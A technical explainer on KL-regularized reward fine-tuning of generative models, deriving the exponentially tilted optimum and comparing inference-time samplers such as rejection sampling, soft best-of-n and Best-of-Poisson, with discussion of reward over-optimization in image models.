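# Exact reward-tilted sampling and the optimum of KL-regularized fine-tuning

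## What are the base model, the reward and the KL penalty?

Reward fine-tuning is a second stage of training for generative models, which produce images, text and other data. A developer takes a model that already imitates a large body of data, chooses a function that scores each output, and adjusts the model until its outputs score higher. Scores are imperfect measures of quality, so many developers add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With this penalty, the ideal output distribution has an exact formula. Newer methods try to sample from that distribution without further training.

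### The base model

A generative model is a probability distribution over outputs. If you give the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion the prompt "fox" a thousand times, you might get several hundred photographs of red foxes and some cartoons, but in practice never a page of legible Latin. The base model is the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, and p0(x) is the probability that it produces output x. This distribution depends on the prompt, but the formulas omit the prompt because it stays fixed within each calculation.

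Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns an array of random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current array and the sampler removes part of it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps per image in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

Drawing an image from p0 is therefore easy. *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) points out that computing p0(x) for a particular finished image is much harder, because it means solving a differential equation along the path between image and noise. A scoring function built for clean images can also give unreliable scores on the noisy, half-finished ones.

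### The proxy reward and the true reward

A reward function r assigns a number r(x) to each output x. Some rewards can be computed with a few lines of code, such as the size of an image file after compression. But nobody can write a formula for how good a picture is, so most rewards of interest are reward models, which are neural networks that researchers train to predict human judgements, either ratings of single outputs or choices between two.

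A common reward for images is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets. According to *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), LAION gathered images that people had rated from 1 to 10 by how much they liked them, and fitted a linear model to predict the rating. The model's input is a list of numbers that summarizes the image, produced by OpenAI's CLIP network, and does not include the prompt.

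Suppose someone asks for an abstract painting in flat, muddy colours. The true reward, v, is how well a picture serves that request. The aesthetic score is only a proxy reward, the computable number that drives the optimization. It doesn't depend on the request, so a glossy, realistic landscape can easily outscore a faithful abstract. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the predictor over 81,444 artworks and found a median score of 5.87 for realism and 4.94 for abstract painting. The predictor gave 6 or more to 4,155 of the 10,733 realist works and to none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. They also traced the training ratings mostly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. The predictor may well be a decent guide to what those raters like, but that is different from what the person asking for a muddy abstract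 wants.

A reward model that sees the prompt can still prefer an image that ignores it. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested HPSv3, which scores an image together with its prompt, on requests for deliberately unattractive pictures. For one prompt that called for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality look, the picture that followed the request scored 0.17, and a conventionally pretty one scored 11.56. Reward models can also favor images with visible defects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one with visible artifacts. An aesthetic score built on CLIP was higher for the defective image in 118 pairs, compared with the 101 expected by chance.

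Nobody can compute v, so experimenters measure it with stand-ins. These include a held-out reward, which is a second reward model that plays no part in the optimization, and a "gold" reward model that takes the place of human annotators. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a language reward model with 70 billion parameters to choose between pairs of answers, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those choices, and tracked the gold score while they optimized the proxies. This setup makes the "truth" available for every output. Held-out rewards can share the proxy's blind spots. On the artifact pairs of Hong and colleagues, the best of eight existing reward models was only 68% accurate.

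Developers may also have used the proxy to select the base model's training data. Schuhmann reports that the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on images that LAION's predictor had scored at 5 or above. So even before fine-tuning, p0 is skewed towards images that this predictor scores highly.

### KL divergence

Let q be any other distribution over the same outputs, for example that of a fine-tuned model. Its KL divergence from the base model is

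KL(q‖p0) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p0(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. In words: draw outputs from q, note for each one the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under q than under p0, and take the average. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Say that for some prompt the base model produces a glossy image 20% of the time and a plain one 80% of the time, and that a new model produces each half of the time. Then

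KL(q‖p0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.193, so the order matters, and the divergence is a "distance" only in a loose sense. A model that produces only glossy images has a divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.609. If only one in a thousand of the base model's images were glossy, the divergence would be ln(1000) = 6.9, little more than four times as large even though glossy images would be 200 times rarer. Only outputs to which the base model gives zero probability are out of reach, because the ratio q/p0 then has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite.

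KL divergence depends only on probabilities. Raising the probability of a glossy image from 20% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.223, whether the glossy images are better or worse than the plain ones.

### The objective and the temperature

KL-regularized fine-tuning looks for the distribution q that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E_q[r] − β · KL(q‖p0).

E_q[r] is the average proxy reward of outputs drawn from q. The temperature β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each unit of divergence. In the example, suppose a glossy image gets a reward of 1 and a plain one gets 0. Four candidate models then compare as follows.

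| Share of glossy images | Average reward | KL from base model | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (base model) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.146 | −0.25 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.609 | −0.61 | 0.60 |

At β = 1, the half-and-half model is the best of the four. At β = 0.25, the divergence penalty is smaller and the model with 90% glossy images is best. It slightly beats the all-glossy model because keeping 10% plain images lowers the reward only a little but reduces the divergence considerably. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and only the highest-scoring outputs remain. As β grows, the best q moves back towards the base model. A lower temperature β therefore means stronger optimization, and it is often convenient to use the optimization strength λ = 1/β instead. The best of all possible q, not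 just these four, is the tilted distribution p*, which is the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized.

The true reward v appears nowhere in the table. If the person wanted a plain image, every figure would be the same.

A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, aesthetic scores lie between about 5.5 and 8, while PickScore, a reward model that other researchers trained on people's choices between images, lies between about 0.22 and 0.26. A β at which the KL penalty barely restrains the aesthetic score would leave PickScore with almost no effect on the optimum.

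Notation also varies across the literature. Kim and colleagues write α for the temperature, and Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, writes β for the inverse temperature, called λ above. Some authors replace the penalty with a budget. Aouad and colleagues, for example, maximize the average proxy reward subject to a divergence of at most K. Both versions express the same trade-off, and a larger budget corresponds to a lower temperature.

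### Changing the weights or changing the sampling

The objective contains a distribution q and no mention of how to produce it. Developers have two routes.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it generates. In reinforcement learning, the training program draws images from the current model, scores them, and makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more probable. Clark and colleagues used a shortcut that works when the reward is differentiable. They traced the calculation back through the sampling steps to compute how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the final score, and moved the weights in the direction that raised it. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards generating each image takes about as much as before. Some fine-tuning methods leave out the KL penalty. The basic objective of Clark and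 colleagues is the average reward alone, which amounts to β = 0, although they tried a KL term in a side experiment.

The other route changes the sampling procedure and keeps the base model fixed. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines inference-time alignment this way and applies it to both image diffusion models and language models that generate text by diffusion. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many partial samples, called particles, side by side, and repeatedly drops the unpromising ones and duplicates the promising ones while they are still noisy. These methods need no training run, but they need extra computation for every image.

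Many inference-time methods start from the same objective as fine-tuning. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), for instance, starts with a reward term and a KL term and derives the same tilted distribution, which it uses as its standard target. These methods are meant to return a sample from that distribution, which need not be the best-scoring output. Lu illustrates the difference with a distribution that has two separate peaks of equal weight. An optimizer may correctly return just one peak, whereas a sampler has to visit each half of the time.

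### Reward hacking, misspecification and optimizer error

Reward hacking, also called over-optimization, happens when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, because optimization favours outputs that the proxy scores too highly. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on LAION's aesthetic score, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The images improved at first, but with more training they became near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Hong and colleagues got over-saturated colours when they trained a different image generator on a human-preference score, and they found duplicated limbs and merged objects under every reward they tried.

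An over-optimized model scores higher on the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong thing to measure. This differs from overfitting in the usual sense, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Reward misspecification and optimizer error can each spoil the result. Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. It exists before any optimization, so abstract painting gets low marks whether or not a developer ever uses the score for training. Optimizer error is the difference between the distribution that training or sampling produces and the intended tilted distribution. Lambert lists three sources of error behind over-optimized chatbots. A reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, or may have learned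 them badly from limited data, and both are misspecification. The third source, error in training the language model itself, is optimizer error.

Either fault can occur without the other. A bad training run could lose most of the variety in the tilted distribution even if the reward were flawless. A misspecified reward need not do harm at every temperature, since a mild push towards higher aesthetic scores may improve most pictures even if a stronger push would ruin them.

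Researchers disagree about what causes the observed reward hacking. Clark and colleagues took the collapse of their animal pictures as a sign that the rewards were deficient. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disagrees and calls hacking an unavoidable result of maximizing expected reward, at least when the maximization is unrestricted. Kim and colleagues mainly blame the method, and present SMC sampling from the tilted distribution as a way to avoid over-optimization.

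Freezing a model's weights does not by itself prevent reward hacking. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that two held-out rewards fell steadily when the experimenters adjusted only a frozen model's starting noise to raise the aesthetic score, with no regularization. In language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Neither result shows what an exact sampler would do, because adjusting the noise is a search for high scores and best-of-n does not in general reproduce the tilted distribution.

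Suppose a sampler has no optimizer error and uses the same base model, flawed proxy reward and temperature as a fine-tuning run, so that both target the same distribution. Would the sampler avoid the reward hacking seen in fine-tuned models?

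## Why is the tilted distribution the exact optimum?

Comparing a perfect sampler with a perfectly fine-tuned model makes sense only if the objective has a single best distribution that both could reach. Under a few conditions, it does. The proof uses some algebra and the fact that KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise.

### The derivation

The tilted distribution is

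p*(x) = p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β · ln( p*(x) / p0(x) ) + β · ln Z.

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective J(q) = E_q[r] − β · KL(q‖p0), and write the KL term as an average too:

J(q) = E_q[ β · ln(p*/p0) + β · ln Z ] − β · E_q[ ln(q/p0) ]

J(q) = β · ln Z + β · E_q[ ln(p*/p0) − ln(q/p0) ]

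J(q) = β · ln Z − β · E_q[ ln(q/p*) ]

J(q) = β · ln Z − β · KL(q‖p*).

The constant β · ln Z comes out of the average in the second line. The two copies of p0 cancel in the third line, and what remains is by definition the KL divergence of q from p*.

In the last line, q appears only in the KL term, which can lower J but never raise it, so J is at most β · ln Z. The KL term is zero exactly when q equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum.

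The fact about KL divergence has a short proof of its own. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p*/q gives

−KL(q‖p*) = E_q[ ln(p*/q) ] ≤ E_q[ p*/q ] − 1 ≤ 0,

because E_q[p*/q] adds up p* over the outputs that q can produce, and that sum is at most 1.

The last line of the derivation also shows that any other distribution q falls short of the optimal J by exactly β · KL(q‖p*). A training run that raises J by 0.01 therefore reduces the model's divergence from p* by exactly 0.01/β, even though p* appears nowhere in the training code. This divergence is different from KL(q‖p0), which is the penalty for moving away from the base model.

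The formula for p* is easiest to read as a rule about pairs of outputs:

p*(x) / p*(y) = ( p0(x) / p0(y) ) · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β ).

The tilted distribution p* depends only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward changes Z but not p*. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative frequency they had in the base model, so tilting preserves the variety among such outputs. An output that is a million times rarer than another in the base model becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β.

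### A two-output example

Suppose the base model produces output A with probability 0.9 and output B with probability 0.1. A has reward 0, B has reward 1, and β = 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is 1 for A and e² = 7.389 for B, so

Z = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7.389 = 1.639.

Dividing 0.9 and 0.7389 by Z gives p* = (0.549, 0.451). The maximum value of the objective is 0.5 · ln 1.639 = 0.247.

| Probability of B | Average reward | KL from base | J | KL from p* | Shortfall |
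|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.294 | 0.147 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.154 | 0.223 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 45.1% (p*) | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.247 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 2.303 | −0.151 | 0.797 | 0.398 |

The base model makes a good check, because it pays no penalty and its J is simply its average reward, 0.100. That is 0.147 below the maximum. Computed the other way, its divergence from p* is

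0.9 · ln(0.9/0.549) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.451) = 0.445 − 0.151 = 0.294,

and half of that is 0.147. Always choosing B gives more than twice the average reward of p*, yet it leaves J lower than doing nothing at all.

The formula also gives the exact optimum for the earlier example of glossy and plain images, where the table compared only four candidates. The base model made 20% glossy images, and the optimum has 40% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.25.

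### When the result holds

The temperature β has to be positive. *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024), which treats the same problem with a loss in place of a reward, assumes this and obtains a unique solution. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and every distribution over the top-scoring outputs is optimal. If a single output has the top score, the optimum is to produce that output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Fine-tuning methods with no KL term therefore have no tilted distribution as their target. If β is negative, the same algebra still gives p*, but the KL term changes sign and p* becomes the worst distribution instead of the best.

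Z must also be finite. It always is when the reward has an upper limit, or when there are finitely many possible outputs and every reward is finite, as with images of a fixed size and a fixed number of colours. With continuous outputs, which theorists often use, Z can be infinite if very high rewards are not rare enough under the base model. Then p* does not exist, because dividing by an infinite Z does not give a probability distribution, and J has no upper bound. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) states the finite-Z condition in its version of the proof. It also assumes that the average rewards and the divergences are finite, so that J is never infinity minus infinity.

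A competing distribution must put no probability where the base model has none, because the KL penalty would otherwise make J minus infinity. The tilted distribution meets this requirement because it multiplies each base probability by a finite factor, which leaves zeros at zero. *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2022) proves that the solution and the reference distribution give positive probability to the same outputs. So with finite rewards, tilting makes outputs more or less common but never adds or removes one. If the penalty were on squared differences in probability instead of KL, it would stay finite for new outputs, and a high enough reward could add them.

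The last condition is the hardest to meet in practice. The proof allows q to be any distribution, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Korbak and colleagues note that p* may lie outside the set a given network can represent. The shortfall identity still holds for every distribution inside the set, so the best network is the one with the smallest KL(q‖p*). If a network in the example could not produce B more than 30% of the time, its best distribution would produce B exactly 30% of the time, with a shortfall of 0.024.

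Some failures of this kind lower the objective only slightly, which is a little worrying. If p* has two separate clusters of images, each with probability one half, and a network reproduces one perfectly but never produces the other, its divergence from p* is ln 2. It therefore loses only 0.69β for dropping half of the variety. Korbak and colleagues mention a training method that minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(p*‖q), which is infinite when the network drops a cluster. Both methods have the same optimum, p*, and their best solutions differ only when the network cannot reach it.

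### The special problem of diffusion models

Diffusion models often lack this freedom, whatever the size of the network, because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) explains that this also makes the KL divergence between two distributions of finished images intractable. A diffusion model does give a probability for each denoising step, so some developers instead penalize the divergence between whole trajectories, from the initial noise to the image. The trajectory divergence is never smaller than the divergence between the images.

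The derivation also works for trajectories. The best distribution over trajectories is the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward of the final image, and renormalized. Its final images follow p* exactly. This optimum also favors starting noises that tend to lead to higher-reward images. An ordinary diffusion model always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian distribution, so it can at best tilt the images separately for each starting noise. The resulting mixture generally differs from p*. Anil and colleagues call this the initial value function bias problem.

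With a deterministic sampler, the effect is so large that the reward has no influence on the optimum. Each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so there is nothing to tilt once the noise is fixed. Any change to the path would make the trajectory penalty infinite, so the optimum is the base model.

Shin and colleagues avoid the problem by tilting the noise. They work with generators that turn noise z into an image g(z) in one or a few deterministic steps, and they multiply the Gaussian probability of z by exp(r(g(z))/β). Passing this tilted noise through the unchanged generator gives images that follow p* exactly, because all the noises that lead to a given image carry the same factor, so the image's total probability is multiplied by that factor too. The tilted noise distribution and p* also have the same normalizer Z. In practice, they have to train a second network to produce the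 tilted noise, and that network only approximates it.

### A hard limit on the divergence

Replacing the penalty with a budget, so that KL(q‖p0) may be at most K, leads to the same family of tilted distributions.

To see why, choose a temperature β and let K be the divergence of its tilted distribution from the base model. For any q within the budget,

E_q[r] = J(q) + β · KL(q‖p0) ≤ J(p*) + β · K = E_p*[r].

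So no distribution within the budget has a higher average reward than p*. In the two-output example, a budget of 0.408 gives the same optimum as a temperature of 0.5. Lowering β moves p* steadily further from the base model, so each budget corresponds to one temperature, up to the divergence at which only top-scoring outputs remain. In the example, that divergence is ln 10 = 2.303, and any budget beyond it goes unused.

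*S^3* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026), which studies diffusion language models, starts from the hard limit and arrives at the same exponential form. The two versions behave differently when the reward or the prompt changes. Multiplying the reward by ten strengthens the tilt if β is fixed, but changes nothing if the budget is fixed, because the matching temperature also rises tenfold. One value of β can also move the model far on one prompt and hardly at all on another, whereas a budget caps the movement on each.

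The budget version also shows how much the average reward can rise for a given divergence. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting shifts the curve upwards by σ²/β and produces a divergence of σ²/(2β²). With a budget of K, the average reward therefore rises by σ · √(2K), so quadrupling the budget doubles the gain. Korbak and colleagues report that other researchers had seen reward grow roughly with the square root of the divergence during language model training, which their own account did not yet explain. A bell curve of rewards is enough to produce this square-root growth, at least for the exact optimum.

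### The Bayesian reading

To update a probability distribution on evidence with Bayes' rule, you multiply the prior probability of each possibility by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true) and then renormalize. p* has the same form, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues make this precise with an imaginary yes-or-no event. Suppose r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive, so exp(r(x)) is that probability. With β = 1, p* is then the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive. This interpretation requires rewards that are never positive, since a probability cannot exceed 1. If a reward has an upper limit, subtracting the maximum from every score meets this requirement without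 changing p*.

In the two-output example, subtracting 1 turns the rewards into −1 for A and 0 for B. At β = 0.5, the acceptance probabilities are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for A and 1 for B. Out of 1,000 outputs from the base model, about 900 are A and 100 are B. About 122 of the A's and all of the B's are accepted, so B makes up 45% of the accepted outputs, as in p*.

On this reading, fine-tuning and sampling are two standard ways of doing the same calculation. Statisticians who cannot compute a posterior directly may use variational inference, which searches for the closest distribution in some convenient family, or they may draw samples from the posterior. KL-regularized fine-tuning is variational inference. Korbak and colleagues classify methods that change only the generation procedure as sampling. They also distinguish choosing a target that doesn't capture people's preferences from approximating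 the target badly. These two failures are close to what earlier paragraphs called reward misspecification and optimizer error.

The weak point is the likelihood. In ordinary statistics, the likelihood describes how the world produces the evidence we observe. Here the "evidence" is an assumption that the output is good, with "good" defined by the reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy, and that annotators may be biased towards particular varieties of language. If a classifier wrongly scores a dialect as rude, even an exact update will give the distribution of texts that the classifier would pass, which will contain fewer texts in that dialect.

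The temperature also fits poorly with the Bayesian interpretation. Halving β squares the likelihood, as Bayes' rule would if a second, independent judge had approved the same output. But with only one judge, lowering the temperature counts the same verdict several times, errors included, without adding any information. I think p* is more fairly described as a posterior under an assumed likelihood than as what a rational observer should believe about good outputs.

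### From information projection to diffusion models

The mathematics is much older than reward fine-tuning. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied how to find the distribution in a convex set with the smallest KL divergence from a given distribution. He called this distribution an I-projection, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular onto a plane, and credited Solomon Kullback with showing how basic such problems are to statistics. If the set consists of all distributions with a prescribed average of some function, the I-projection is in general an exponential tilt by that function. When the function is the reward, p* has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution with the same average reward.

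Csiszar also proved a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. For any q whose average reward equals that of p*,

KL(q‖p0) = KL(q‖p*) + KL(p*‖p0).

This is the shortfall identity in a special case. When the two average rewards are equal they cancel, and only the divergences are left.

Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan approached the subject through the probabilities of rare events. Their variational formula states that

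ln E_p0[exp(f)] = max over q of { E_q[f] − KL(q‖p0) }.

Setting f = r/β and multiplying by β turns the left side into β · ln Z, the maximum of J. *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (2014) credits a 1975 paper with the general proof of the formula, while *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) cites a 1983 paper. Some textbook proofs show only that no q gives a value greater than the left side. *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors and the Moments* (2025) derives that inequality from the exact identity, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) argues for stating the identity itself, because the inequality omits the gap between the two sides.

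Learning theorists used the formula well before anyone fine-tuned an image generator with it. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) applies it to distributions over predictors, where the aim is low average training error without moving too far from a prior. The optimum is again an exponential tilt, called the Gibbs posterior. In reinforcement learning, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traces the treatment of good decisions as Bayesian inference back to 1997.

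The optimum was already known, and the penalized objective was already common in language-model training, when Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that the KL term is what makes the method work. They observed that maximizing reward without it leads to collapse, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do well. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops this into the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of matching a target distribution.

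Work on diffusion models now tends to take the result as a starting point. Anil and colleagues (2025) derive it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for constrained optimization, and use it to analyse fine-tuning on selected samples. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) starts from the tilted distribution and presents both steering during sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning as ways to reach it. Hwang and colleagues use the equivalence for language-model agents whose weights they cannot access. They prove line by line that the two problems have the same solution, then use sequential Monte Carlo to target the distribution that fine-tuning would have targeted.

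## Which inference-time methods sample from that optimum, and how exactly?

The formula for p* gives the relative probability of any two outputs, but no procedure for producing one. Computing Z directly would mean summing over every possible image. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle for text. To pick the next word from the tilted distribution, a program would have to sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. An old method does draw from p* exactly without computing Z, though very slowly, so the paper's conclusion that tilted distributions are impossible to realize in practice is a little too strong.

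### Rejection sampling

Let r_max be the highest reward that any output can get. Rejection sampling repeats two steps:

1. Draw an output x from the base model.
2. Accept x with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

The first accepted output is an exact draw from p*. On any try, the probability of drawing x and then accepting it is p0(x) · exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). Summing over all outputs gives the acceptance rate, Z · exp(−r_max/β). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels exp(−r_max/β) and leaves p*(x).

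Something that succeeds with probability A on each try takes 1/A tries on average, so

expected number of tries = exp(r_max/β) / Z.

The average number of tries also equals p*(x)/p0(x) for a top-scoring output x, which is the factor by which tilting multiplies that output's probability. In the earlier example, with 90% A, 10% B and β = 0.5, the factor is 0.451/0.1, or about 4.5 tries. Lowering β can never raise the average above ten tries there, because one output in ten is already a B.

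Rejection sampling is much less efficient for images, because the best image under a reward model may be one that the base model would almost never produce. Suppose the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the highest possible reward is 5σ above the average. Rejection sampling then has to generate about 90 complete images for each one it accepts at β = σ, 3,000 at β = σ/2 and 37,000 at β = σ/3. β = σ/3 is not an extreme setting, since the KL divergence of p* from the base model is only about 4.5.

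The method also needs to know r_max, and a neural reward model rarely comes with a known maximum. A guess that is too high by c keeps the method exact but multiplies the number of tries by exp(c/β). A guess that is too low breaks it. The acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, so all outputs above the guess get the same weight, and the result is a tilt by a reward with its top cut off. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, point out that an existing language-model algorithm needs advance knowledge of such a bound because it uses rejection sampling. (This is Yiping Lu, not the Lu of the lecture notes.)

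### Choosing among n outputs

Most users would rather fix the cost in advance. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model and picks one at random, choosing output i with probability

exp(r(x_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(x_j)/β).

This method applies the tilt to a small random sample instead of the whole base distribution. It needs no r_max, and the sum has only n terms. Ordinary best-of-n always takes the highest-scoring sample. The two methods behave very differently as n grows in the two-output example, where p* gives B 45.1% of the time.

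| n | Share of B, best-of-n | Share of B, soft best-of-n at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 25% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 44% |
| Limit | 100% | 45.1% |

Soft best-of-n undershoots when n is small because the sample often contains no B. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's KL error is of order 1/n and that this rate is tight.

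A bound of this kind takes only a few lines. Write w for exp(r/β), so that Z is the base-model average of w. If output x is among the n samples, the other n − 1 have a total weight of (n − 1)Z on average. Because 1/s is a convex function of s, the average of 1/s is at least 1 divided by the average of s, so soft best-of-n produces x with probability at least p0(x) · w(x) · n / (w(x) + (n − 1)Z). Comparing this with p*(x) = p0(x) · w(x)/Z and averaging the logarithm of the ratio over p* gives

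KL(p*‖soft best-of-n) ≤ ( E_p0[w²]/Z² − 1 ) / n.

The constant in brackets measures how unequal the weights are. For the bell curve above at β = σ/2 it is about 45, so with 1,000 draws the error is at most 0.045. Rejection sampling at the same temperature is exact but needs three times as many draws on average. The constant grows quickly as β falls, so at low enough β soft best-of-n also needs a very large number of draws to find rare high-reward outputs.

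Ordinary best-of-n has no temperature and uses only the ranking of the outputs. If the rewards of three outputs change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 100, best-of-n behaves the same, but p* at any fixed β changes a great deal. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) review the theory in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* and report that best-of-n approaches the tilt asymptotically under certain simplifying assumptions, but need not approximate it in general. In a numerical comparison in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, best-of-n fell clearly short of the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence until n reached about 50.

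Khalaf and colleagues found that a small change brings best-of-n much closer. Their Best-of-Poisson sampler first draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, a standard distribution for counts of random events, and then runs best-of-n with n = n′ + 1. Suppose the base model's rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of n rewards is below x with probability xⁿ. Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives x · exp(μ(x − 1)), and differentiating gives the density of the selected reward:

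(μx + 1) · exp(μ(x − 1)).

The exponential factor is a tilt with strength μ, so the distribution differs from an exact tilt only by the slowly changing factor μx + 1. With μ = 10, or 11 draws on average, the average reward is 0.91. The exact tilt with the same average reward has λ ≈ 11.1.

Khalaf and colleagues compared Best-of-Poisson with the tilted distribution at equal average reward and found numerically that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 greater. By the Pythagorean identity for KL divergence, this difference equals the divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the tilted distribution. A standard inequality, given by Lu, then implies that the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most about six percentage points.

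The weak point is the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues argue that this loses little generality, because each score can be replaced by its rank among the base model's outputs. But that replacement changes the target distribution. For two outputs at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of a normal distribution of scores with standard deviation σ, tilting by score at β = σ/2 multiplies the odds of the better one by 4.6, while tilting by rank with λ = 11 multiplies them by only 1.1. Best-of-Poisson is nearly exact when the reward is a rank, but it can be far off for a raw aesthetic score.

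### The look-ahead value

All of these methods generate each image completely before computing its reward. Because a diffusion model takes many steps per image, a sampler could save computation by abandoning bad images early. Doing this without distorting the result requires knowing the value of a half-finished image.

Let x_T be the starting noise, x_t the noisy image with t steps still to go, and x0 the clean image. The exact look-ahead value is

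V_t(x_t) = β · log E[ exp(r(x0)/β) | x_t ],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might finish the image from x_t. At t = 0 nothing remains to be done, so V_0 is just the reward.

The look-ahead value is not the average final reward. Suppose a noisy image has an even chance of finishing with reward 0 or 1, and β = 0.25. The average reward is 0.5, but

V_t = 0.25 · ln( (1 + e⁴)/2 ) = 0.83.

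The value is higher because the tilt will later favor good endings, so bad ones get less weight. Lu shows that the two quantities agree to first order when the tilt is weak.

With exact look-ahead values, a sampler could draw from p* one step at a time. It would multiply the base model's probability of each step from x_t to x_{t−1} by exp((V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t))/β). These probabilities need no further normalization, because the exact values satisfy

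exp(V_t(x_t)/β) = E[ exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/β) | x_t ].

Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate values cancel in pairs and leave the factor exp((r(x0) − V_T(x_T))/β). If the sampler also multiplies the probability of each starting noise by exp(V_T(x_T)/β) and renormalizes, only exp(r(x0)/β) remains, and the images follow p*.

The exact value is impractical to compute, because estimating it for one noisy image would mean finishing that image many times, and at low temperature a few rare, high-reward completions would dominate the average. Most methods therefore have the network predict a single clean image and use that image's reward. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) describes this as the common substitute, along with the slower option of running the base model to the end once.

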